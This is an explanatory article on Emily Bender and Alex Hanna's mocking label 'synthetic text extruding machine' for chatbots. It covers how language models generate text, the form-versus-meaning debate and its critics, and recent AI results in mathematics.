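# "Synthetic text extruding machine": Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's name for AI chatbots

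## What the phrase means and where it comes from

"Synthetic text extruding machine", or "text extruder" for short, is a mocking name for large language models (LLMs) and the chatbots built on them, such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The linguist Emily M. Bender, often together with the sociologist Alex Hanna, uses the name for systems whose output looks like human communication although no mind is trying to communicate anything through it. The comparison is with an industrial extruder, which pushes soft material through a shaped opening. The full name's initials spell STEM, the abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

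Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, is a computational linguist who works on semantics and on grammars for many languages. She was already well known for a 2021 paper that called LLMs "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and previously worked on Google's Ethical AI team.

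### The podcast and the book

The phrase is part of a running joke with a serious purpose. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna trace their podcast to an April 2022 group chat with the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell about how to answer inflated claims about AI made in long papers, interviews or articles. Mitchell suggested the format of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters talk over bad science fiction films. A few months later, Bender found a blog post that suited the format, written by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and with an estimated reading time of sixty minutes. Hanna was a fan of the show, but Bender admitted in an interview, *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (Hendrix, 2023), that she had never watched it.

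Bender and Hanna went live on the streaming site Twitch on 31 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Can Machines Learn To Behave?*, Hanna and Bender (2022) promised listeners "catharsis in this age of AI hype". AI hype is their term for inflated claims about AI, whether of benefit or disaster. They had expected to cover the blog post in about an hour, but it took three sessions, and they continued streaming afterwards. In 2023 they began releasing the recordings as a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*.

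Harper published their book, *The AI Con*, a guide for the general public to spotting and resisting such hype, on 13 May 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews. Bender and Hanna had met in person for the first time only that March. On the third-anniversary episode of their show, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Hanna and Bender (2025) counted 250,000 downloads, about half of them from 2025, and Hanna thought the book had helped. The show is still running, and Bender and Hanna released an episode on 24 November 2026.

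### How an LLM produces text

Before chatbots, language models did simpler jobs, such as helping software read scanned pages. The software may be unable to tell from the ink whether a word is "modern" or "modem". A language model can help it choose, because "modern history" is a much more likely string than "modem history". In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call such text recognition a useful tool for many research projects and note that it improves as language models do.

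Generating text takes the same kind of model and runs it differently. Bender, in slides for a talk in September 2023, described it as turning a ranking system inside out: the question "Which string is more plausible?" becomes "What word comes next?" At each step the LLM computes

p(next word | words so far),

which reads "the probability of the next word, given the words so far", for every word in its vocabulary. The program then picks one word, usually at random but in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often only parts of words.) Suppose the text so far is "The soup is". The probabilities below are made up.

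| Words so far | Probabilities for what comes next | Picked |
|---|---|---|
| The soup is | "too" 0.40, "hot" 0.30, "cold" 0.15, everything else 0.15 | "too" |
| The soup is too | "salty" 0.45, "hot" 0.35, "thin" 0.05, everything else 0.15 | "hot" |
| The soup is too hot | full stop 0.60, "to" 0.25, "for" 0.10, everything else 0.05 | full stop |

The chance of getting this exact ending is the product of the three picks' probabilities, 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.084, or about one in twelve. A second run might give "The soup is cold." A program that always took the most likely word would have picked "salty" at the second step. The procedure doesn't depend on whether any actual soup is hot. The probabilities come from training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next in the training text.

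The idea is much older than the computers that made it practical. In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review essay on the book, James Gleick (2025) describes a 1950 experiment by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon asked his wife Betty, a mathematician, to guess a passage from a book of detective stories one letter at a time, and corrected her whenever she missed. She guessed 69 percent of the letters, which Shannon took as a measure of her unconscious knowledge of the statistics of English. An LLM is trained on the same guessing game, with a neural network making the guesses and a good part of the internet as the text.

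Gleick adds that ChatGPT is "still just generating strings of words and phrases probabilistically". This describes the generation loop correctly, but it doesn't cover what happens inside the model when it calculates the probabilities. Whether the word "just" is accurate depends on what happens there.

Developers have also added training methods and software around the loop. Reinforcement learning is further training that makes rewarded outputs, such as correct answers, more likely. In an AI agent, other software turns the model's output into actions, such as running code or sending email. In both cases, the LLM still produces its text one piece at a time.

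### The four words

**Synthetic** marks the text as manufactured. Readers normally assume that a person wrote what they are reading, and Bender and Hanna want the label to cancel that assumption. The word also fits their habit of describing such text as a pollutant. In their Scientific American opinion article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they warned of a "synthetic text spill", a phrase that evokes an oil spill.

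**Text** is a narrow name for the product. Bender and Hanna say the machine produces only strings of words, which a user then reads as an answer, while companies advertise answers, advice and information. In the same article, they compare LLMs to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that shows a stock reply when someone shakes it. The user frames the prompt as a question and interprets whatever comes up. Bender also refuses to call the process writing, which she considers something people do to refine their ideas and share them.

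Most of the joke is in the word "extruding". In a plastics factory, pellets go into a heated barrel, where a turning screw melts them and pushes the plastic out through a die, a plate with a shaped hole. The hole determines the cross-section, so a ring-shaped one makes pipe. *3DEVO Launches Filament Maker X10 for Automated Filament Production* (Stevenson, 2026) describes a compact extruder that turns powder, pellets or ground-up scrap into finished spools of the plastic thread that 3D printers use. The manufacturer advertises it for "continuous, unattended production".

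The book explicitly draws a parallel with plastic. According to the review in Green Social Thought, which places the full phrase on page 31, LLMs force collections of language through complicated algorithms, and the product looks like language but has no human thinking behind it.

Taken literally, the comparison is a little off. A pipe is made of the plastic from the pellets, whereas training text is used before anyone types a prompt, to set the network's numbers. That makes it more like the pattern from which a toolmaker cuts the die. A die also produces the same profile every time, while a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on each run. The comparison does hold for the absence of a speaker, since extruded pipe has a definite and useful shape but nobody is using it to tell anyone anything.

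The education blog Curmudgucation (2025) gives a further reason for choosing the verb "extrude". English has hardly any words for producing meaningful strings of words with no intelligence behind the act. "Write" and "compose" both imply a person, and so does "type", the verb in Truman Capote's insult "That's not writing, that's typing". "There are no circumstances under which a real live human extrudes anything," the post maintains, and it lists things that machines extrude: soft plastic, modelling dough from a toy press, and "pink slime", the nickname of a processed beef filler. Strictly speaking, a child works the toy press and a cook extrudes icing from a piping bag, but nobody would say that a person had extruded a letter.

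**Machine** presents a chatbot as a tool, unlike "assistant" or "companion", which present it as a person. The word also fits Bender and Hanna's general preference for discussing particular kinds of automation rather than "AI". Their book distinguishes five kinds: systems that make consequential decisions, such as who gets a loan; systems that classify inputs; systems that recommend films or products; systems that transcribe or translate; and systems that generate text and images. They call the last kind "synthetic media machines", and a text extruder is one that produces text. The label therefore does not cover face recognition or credit scoring, though salespeople often call all of these systems "AI".

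### Dated uses and variants

Bender used the word "synthesis" before "extrusion". UCLA Library's (2023) announcement of her talk on 5 June 2023 described ChatGPT and all other language models as "nothing more than ungrounded text synthesis machines", where "ungrounded" means without a connection to anything outside the text. "Synthesis" is an established engineering term, as in speech synthesis, but unlike "extrusion" it can sound like praise, since students get good marks for synthesising their sources.

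The earliest use of the new verb found so far is from 2 July 2023, in the interview with Hendrix. Bender was replying to people who had called her and Gebru "capability deniers". She argued that such people are fooling themselves when they make sense of plausible text from the machine, and said of that text, "I've been starting to call it extruded". Her wording suggests she had already been using the term for some weeks or months. She and Hanna had been talking on air for most of a year by then, so an earlier recording may well contain the word.

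The earliest example found of the full phrase dates from late November 2023, though it may have been coined earlier. On 22 November, Reuters had reported that OpenAI researchers had warned their board of a powerful discovery, a model known as Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Bender criticized the report in a long thread of social media posts. Near the top, she dismissed the idea that "synthetic text extruding machines are harbingers of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and would turn against humanity. She didn't explain the phrase, which suggests that her followers had seen it before.

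The older term, "text synthesis machine", remained in use alongside the newer wording. The Scientific American article first came out online in August 2023. The version tied to the magazine's February 2024 issue says in consecutive sentences that "text-synthesis machines" have become the most prominent AI systems and that LLMs "extrude remarkably fluent and coherent-seeming text". In the book's opening chapter, Bender and Hanna write "text synthesis machines" on page 7 and "text extruding machines" on page 17, where they describe the machines as far more versatile than ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions.

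By 2026 the phrase had several variants. In their newsletter of 28 August, Bender and Muldowney write that "the synthetic text extruding machines can look like a solution" to people with unmet needs, and later widen the term to "synthetic media extruding machines" to include images. In an academic paper, Bender (2026) uses the more sober "synthetic media generating machines" and calls the ones that create text LLMs. Whether she makes the joke seems to depend on the audience. She uses "extruding" when arguing with journalists or addressing her own readers, but not in the paper, which lists such systems alongside chess programs and protein-structure software.

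### Who took it up

Most writers who have repeated the phrase were writing about the book, so their use of it is better evidence that reviewers enjoyed it than that it has entered ordinary speech. Some use it as an ordinary noun. GeekWire's May 2025 article on the book passed on Bender and Hanna's advice to rely on trusted sources "rather than text extruding machines". The article neither put the phrase in quotation marks nor explained it, and in the next sentence the reporter made up another term, "AI blenderizers".

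Gleick goes furthest in adopting the phrase. He first quotes it as Bender and Hanna's, right after explaining next-word prediction, so that readers take it as a description of the mechanism. Some paragraphs later, he turns it into an adjective and writes in his own voice about what happens when "synthetically extruded text" goes wrong. His example is a film fan who asked Google whether an actor was in *Heat*, the crime film. The fan got an automated summary saying that Angelina Jolie was not in heat and that the term usually refers to the fertile period of female mammals.

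## The argument that chatbots produce text without meaning

Bender's main argument that a language model's text has no meaning behind it predates both the label and ChatGPT. She developed it with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, when researchers and journalists were writing that models such as Google's BERT "understood" language. Bender and Koller (2020) replied in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that such a model could not learn meaning, however well it scored on tests. The dispute had begun with a blog post and a response to it. A Twitter discussion followed, sometimes called the "2018 Semantics Megathread", according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the debate.

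### From form to meaning

Much depends on how Bender and Koller define their terms. Form is whatever people can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely the communicative intents that people use the forms to convey. With E for the set of expressions and I for the set of intents, they write

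M ⊆ E × I,

which makes meaning a set of pairs (e, i), where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression is then a matter of getting from e back to i.

Listeners need more than the words to understand what a speaker means. They combine an expression's standing meaning, which stays the same whenever anyone uses it, with guesses about the speaker and the situation. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." A "China trip" is normally a journey, but here the listener has to work out that the speaker means a person who has recently been on one.

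Given these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Meaning links forms to communicative intents, which lie outside language.
2. A language model's training data consist only of forms.
3. Forms alone don't reveal which intents people use them to convey.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that linguistic forms don't reveal the intents behind them. Bender put this in common-sense terms to TIME, saying that anyone who expects a system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data" is expecting magic. On this view, more text wouldn't help, because the intents aren't in the text.

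Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction, but weaker evidence that meaning can't be learned from form alone, since television shows pictures along with the words and the children still didn't learn. A limit on infants also may not apply to a system that learns differently and from vastly more text.

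### The octopus and the library

Bender and Koller's best-known support for the argument is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

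The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to respond warmly to messages containing similar words, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller write that it would give itself away at this point if the bear hadn't eaten A first. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

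The story supports both a claim about what the octopus knows and a prediction that its messages will eventually diverge from those of someone who understands English. Current chatbots are evidence against the prediction, since they give sensible advice about bears and do well on much harder tasks. Bender and Koller argued that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That follows only for a learner that memorises, and their own octopus already generalises from one word to others that appear in similar contexts. The claim about knowledge doesn't depend on the prediction, so a defender can still say that the octopus has become a better mimic.

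In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, slides for a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) put her audience in the octopus's place. She asked them to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and Thai food but nobody to talk to. Every document containing pictures or any text that isn't Thai has been removed. She then asked whether they could learn Thai, and how.

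The slides consider several strategies. An illustrated encyclopedia would help, but it has been removed. You could look for short sequences that recur often and guess that they are grammatical elements, like "the" or "-ing" in English. You could also look for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender concludes that a strategy works only if it brings in information from outside the library. The translated book works because you already know what happens in it.

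This version is harder to dismiss than the octopus, since most readers can imagine the shelves and feel stuck. But they feel stuck partly because of human limits. Researchers have built translation systems that learn from two separate collections of text, one in each language, without any translated pairs. The systems rely on words forming similar patterns in both languages. A visitor with superhuman patience and a good memory for English could in principle match the patterns and compile a Thai dictionary.

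Bender and Koller anticipated this. They admitted that if such systems became as accurate as ones that learn from translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That reply is consistent, and in the library the link to the world would come from the visitor's English. But it also means that good performance can hardly count against their argument.

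### Why the output still seems to make sense

Bender and Koller argue that A finds the octopus's reply satisfying, even though the octopus means nothing by it, because she supplies all the meaning herself. She assumes that messages in English come from someone with something to say, works out what B might have wanted to tell her, and credits the octopus with it.

In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, Bender (2023) told the US House Science Committee on 18 October that people make sense of language by instinctively imagining the point of view of whoever produced it. Before ChatGPT, she said, it was safe to assume that coherent text came from a person or a group of people. Readers still assume this about a chatbot's output, even though it comes "without any commitment to its contents".

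Bender used the Magic 8 Ball comparison here too. If someone asks the toy "What should I have for lunch?", it may reply "Signs point to yes", which is nonsense. Players learn to ask only yes-or-no questions, so that any reply will pass for an answer. Bender thinks chatbot users adapt their prompts similarly. She added that computer code strengthens the illusion. A person who turns an English description into a program has to reason about the problem, so people naturally suppose that a machine with the same output has reasoned too.

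The comparison describes the user's role correctly but leaves out a large difference between the machines. The toy's reply doesn't depend on the question. An LLM calculates p(next word | words so far), and those words include the question, which is why a chatbot's answer to the lunch question is about food. Readers bring the same habits of interpretation to both, so those habits can't explain why the toy needs yes-or-no questions and the chatbot doesn't.

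### From parrot to extruder

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", a famous predecessor of this label, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper was mostly about whether language models had become too big, their environmental and financial costs, and the biases in huge, poorly documented collections of text. It also defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probability but "without any reference to meaning".

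In an October 2024 interview, published as the journal article *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said the "stochastic parrot" was meant to show vividly that the models were "doing fake language", with form but no meaning. She remembered feeling on thin ice with that passage, because in late 2020 most people still used language models as components of other systems, such as transcription software, rather than to generate text.

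Like "stochastic parrot", "text extruder" mocks chatbots and denies that their output has meaning, but it avoids some problems that Bender identified, because a factory machine suggests neither an inner life nor word-for-word copying. Parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind", she said, so the noun gives the software more than she wanted to give it. She now thinks the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, is the better source for the image. But even the verb suggests word-for-word copying. "Stochastic", which means random according to a probability distribution, was supposed to rule that out, but Bender conceded that people don't really know the word.

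The newer label also leaves out the training data and probabilities mentioned in the 2021 definition of "stochastic parrot". A parrot gets its phrases from people, but an extruder could be pressing out anything. The newer label is also narrower, because the 2021 definition covers language models in general, while in the interview Bender applied "synthetic text extruding machines" to models run in the mode that generates text. On that usage, a model that helps transcription software choose between two similar-sounding words isn't extruding.

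Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". According to Tyson in *LLM?*, a podcast announcement, the 2021 paper prompted the tweet. Bender said in the interview that Altman was minimising what it is to be human in order to make bigger claims for his systems. She regards "stochastic parrot" as a plain description of an LLM but a dehumanising thing to call a person.

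A remark about Altman's motives doesn't show that he was wrong. Bender gave a better answer when an interviewer passed on a philosopher's joke that he, too, thinks one word after the next. She replied that people who know a language always experience form and meaning together, while a language model gets only form. People can predict text too, as Betty Shannon's letter guessing showed, but in Bender's view they also have access to meaning. Her answer therefore depends on the argument about form and meaning, which researchers have never agreed on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

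### Meaning as a web of concepts

One reply is that words can have meaning without referring to anything outside language. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend conceptual role theory, the view that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. In their example, knowing what "postage stamp" means consists in knowing roughly that you pay for the thing and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. It can't consist in knowing which objects the term picks out, because stamps could be clear glass, or larger than a house, or pheromones in a postal service run by ants, and nobody has considered all of these possibilities in advance. Terms such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are also meaningful, though there is nothing to point at.

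Piantadosi and Hill argue that text is full of evidence about such relations because people's concepts shaped it. They compare learning these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which contains information about gravity because gravity produced it. They also cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which.

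Piantadosi and Hill's examples don't quite work against Bender and Koller, who define meaning by communicative intent and allow that intents can concern bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind. Their definition can therefore accommodate a perpetual motion machine. The claim about relations is a stronger objection. Bender and Koller accept that a model learns *something* about meaning, which they describe as a useful but incomplete reflection of it. Piantadosi and Hill would say that the model has acquired part of the meaning itself, though they agree that other parts are missing, such as what a coconut looks like. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether partial knowledge of meaning should count as meaning. On either view, "without any reference to meaning" seems too strong.

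### Borrowed reference

Another reply, Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), challenges the description of training data as mere form. In its opening example, ants at a picnic happen to trace the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything.

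Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. This is true even if all he has read about Peano is a single false sentence. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still talk about elms when they say "elm". Philosophers call this view externalism. The uses of "Peano" in an LLM's training text also go back to Peano, since people wrote them about him. If a model counts as part of the community, its "Peano" refers to him too, even though it has only had contact with text.

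Mandelkern and Linzen don't present this as proof. They also point out that Bender and Koller ask a different question, which is whether a model can *learn* the link between words and the world. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words *have* such a link, which may be possible even if the model has no access to it. They don't say that the model itself refers to Peano. The sentence on the screen could be about him even if nobody is telling you anything. So Bender could accept their conclusion and still call chatbots text extruders, as long as she stops suggesting that their output only resembles language.

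Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if a speaker's intentions fix one. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention settled which kind of bat the sentence was about. When an LLM produces an ambiguous sentence, no intention settles its meaning, so according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye there is no fact about what the sentence means. They extend the point to unambiguous words, because any string of marks could have had countless other interpretations, and they deny that deferring to a community can stand in for intentions.

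This argument is the label's best philosophical support, but it is weakest for the way people actually use chatbots. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", which means different things for children and adults, they set aside outputs that rely on the user's prompt, but most outputs in a conversation do so to some extent. If a user asks how to oil a cricket bat, there is little doubt which kind of bat the reply is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also call the usefulness of LLMs unquestionable and accept that people can gain knowledge from the outputs, so by "meaningless" they do not mean "worthless".

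### Plans inside the model

The philosophical replies don't establish what happens in the network between prompt and output. Piantadosi and Hill suspected in 2022 that LLMs plan implicitly. Rhyme is a convenient test of this, because someone writing a couplet has to prepare the last word of the second line before reaching it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that language models of various sizes prepare rhymes in advance. At the end of a couplet's first line, the model's internal activity already represents the family of rhymes for the second. The researchers altered that activity using the average difference between its states for different rhymes, which changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. They also found that a model's activity at the end of a question already represents the answer.

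*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes a related experiment with 1,200 couplets. Researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal state, to predict the coming rhyme. The probes did well at the line break, before the second line began, although the signal was weaker or missing in smaller models. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives reason for caution about the timing. The models it examined began the second line "with little planning" and used the first line to find the rhyme only near the end of the second.

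These results make it hard to defend "haphazardly" as a description of current models. They also show why the generation loop is a poor guide to the whole process, since the network can already be preparing a later word while the program prints one word at a time. They weaken Bender and Koller's premises much less. Rhyme is a matter of sound, which they define as form, and they accepted in 2020 that models learn a good deal about form. The prepared answers are harder to reconcile with their premises, because an answer has content. But a communicative intent is something a speaker wants an audience to understand, and preparing a word in advance isn't the same as wanting someone to understand it.

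### Training on more than form

The premise that most needs revision is that a model's training data consist only of forms. Bender and Koller limited this premise to "language models", which they defined as systems trained only to predict strings, and they said that a system could conceivably learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or other information about the world. In a set of slides, Bender (2025) still gave the argument in its original form, with "GPT-3 et al" as the models whose only input is form. That fairly describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but not chatbots whose developers also train them on images and use reinforcement learning.

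Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub but never shown a program running. They argued that it couldn't learn what the programs mean, because a program's meaning is how it turns inputs into outputs. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state which output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller granted that a learner equipped to interpret the tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java.

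Developers now run the code that a model writes and reward the model when the tests pass, which gives it this kind of evidence. English has no such tests, and the nearest equivalent is probably people's ratings of chatbots' answers, which carry some information about what the raters wanted to know.

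## The objection that the label understates what models can do

Many of Bender's critics object that "text extruder" leads people to expect too little of systems that now do hard intellectual work, and that the name rests on an outdated account of LLMs. They don't much care whether an LLM has access to meaning.

### Bubeck against Bender

Sébastien Bubeck made this objection to Bender on 25 March 2025, in a debate at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, was the lead author of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 Microsoft paper that claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4's output. Bender and Hanna had already called that paper "junk science" in their Scientific American article.

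The debate was about whether LLMs understand or only mimic their training data. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim of understanding is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, which nobody can assess while companies hide the data. In her view, sensible output that may look like reasoning only measures how closely the system models its training text. She also distrusted benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because any benchmark is a small selection from a "whole wide world" of tasks.

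Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding. He said people can judge understanding only by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go. He pointed to the speed of progress, from high school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone, and suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped them understand something. By the end, he called LLMs both parrot and spark.

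In an online forum thread about the event, *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), a commenter criticized his method, surprised that an accomplished scientist would argue, in effect, that he had tried a question he was "pretty sure" wasn't in the training set, and it had worked. Bender's explanation has a weakness too, because if every success shows only that the system models its training text closely, no success can count against it, at least while that text stays secret. A better test would use problems whose answers couldn't have been in any training data, but in March 2025 neither debater had a convincing example.

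### What reinforcement learning changes

In 2023 Bender said that a language model's only task is to produce likely next words according to its training text. She made much the same point in her slides for a November 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender 2024), where she wrote that an LLM "learns" only what is likely to come next. This fairly describes the first stage of training, but developers then put chatbots through reinforcement learning, which changes what "likely" means.

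When a program can check the answers, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The training software gives the model a question.
2. The model writes many answers, which vary because of the random picks.
3. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a 0.
4. The software adjusts the network's numbers so that the rewarded answers become more likely, then repeats the process.

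Suppose the question is: "A £100 coat goes up by 10 percent and then comes down by 10 percent. What does it cost now?" Many people would say £100. The right answer is £99, because the second change takes 10 percent off £110. Let p(y) be the probability of an answer y and r(y) its reward, and suppose that each round doubles the weight of correct answers:

new p(y) = p(y) × 2^r(y) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. In the first round Z is 0.60 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.15 = 1.25. All the figures are made up.

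| Answer | Before | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "£100" | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| "£110, less £11, is £99" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Any other wrong answer | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The training text hasn't changed, and "£100" may still be the most common reply in it. The program still generates its answer one word at a time from p(next word | words so far). But those probabilities now depend partly on which answers were correct, so Bender's phrase "according to its training text" is no longer accurate. Without that phrase, her description would be true but contain almost no information, since any program that picks words by probability produces words that are likely according to that program.

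In this example, doubling zero gives zero, so the method can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. A checker that tests only the final figure will also reward a lucky guess or bad reasoning that happens to end in £99. Real training adjusts the network itself, not a table of answers, so practice on problems about coats may improve the model's answers about rents and wages, or have unwanted side effects.

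Rewards can also come from people who rate a chatbot's replies. In *🎯🦜*, the artist Salvaggio (2026) defends the "stochastic parrots" passage line by line, but he has the most trouble with its statement that a model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. He notes that a whole industry calibrates these systems to an imagined reader, though he denies that the model itself imagines anyone. He may be right, but the ratings do shape the text to suit readers, which next-word prediction on old web pages doesn't explain.

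### Problems nobody had solved

In the 2023 article where they called GPT-4's reports junk science, Bender and Hanna wrote that LLMs have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason". OpenAI had claimed that its systems could solve problems not found in their training data. Bender and Hanna replied that "no one can test these claims" because OpenAI wouldn't release or even describe the data.

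This was a reasonable complaint about GPT-4. An exam question may closely resemble one on the internet, and outsiders can't rule that out without the training data. Testing models on unsolved problems avoids this difficulty, provided the problems really are unsolved. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in the literature.

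The result that OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May was different. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. With a larger grid and very carefully chosen spacing, Erdős got about

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this has to happen for every arrangement of points, and most experts believed him for eighty years. OpenAI's model proved him wrong. It showed that for infinitely many values of n there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. That looks tiny, but it doesn't shrink as n grows, and the conjecture said it must.

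Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. In effect, it built a grid in a higher dimension and mapped it onto the plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them, Arul Shankar, wrote that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas".

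The answer can't have been in the training text, because nobody had one. But in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model didn't credit. She thinks the assembled experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent the time looking for one. Bubeck, by then leading OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new: "It just executed like an amazing mathematician." A defender of Bender could still say that the model stitched together pieces of its training data. If so, it combined them correctly throughout a research proof, and human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known tools.

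AI's successes in mathematics extend beyond Erdős's problems, which may be unusually suited to it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes mathematicians trying to work out what is special about these problems, since AI had its greatest mathematical successes there. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem from a different area about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

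OpenAI also published that proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's classic definition of a formal proof: a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". A checker only needs to confirm that each step follows these rules.

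This matters for Bender's argument because she attributes the apparent sense of a chatbot's output to readers' habit of supplying meaning. Lean checks a proof without filling in what the writer might have meant, and it rejects any proof with a gap, however fluent the text. Whatever made the local smoothing proof work was therefore in the proof itself, and the Magic 8 Ball comparison can't explain that.

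However, Hilbert's definition doesn't involve meaning, so a defender of the label can say that a system skilled with form should be good at formal proof. This defense fits Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, but it conflicts with denying that LLMs can reason, unless "reasoning" requires more than getting from premises to a correct and previously unknown conclusion.

### Proofs without explanations

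OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The model solved 63 percent of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than find exceptions. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

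They also found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the results. Bender's complaint about secrecy is therefore still partly justified, because outsiders can check that a proof is correct but cannot study how the model arrived at it.

Others objected to the whole exercise. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) revive an argument they made with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago, that a proof becomes accepted knowledge through a social process in which people read, criticise, simplify and use it. They think a flood of unreadable manuscripts will use up scarce human attention. They call the October release "industrial pollution", which is close to Bender and Hanna's language about synthetic text.

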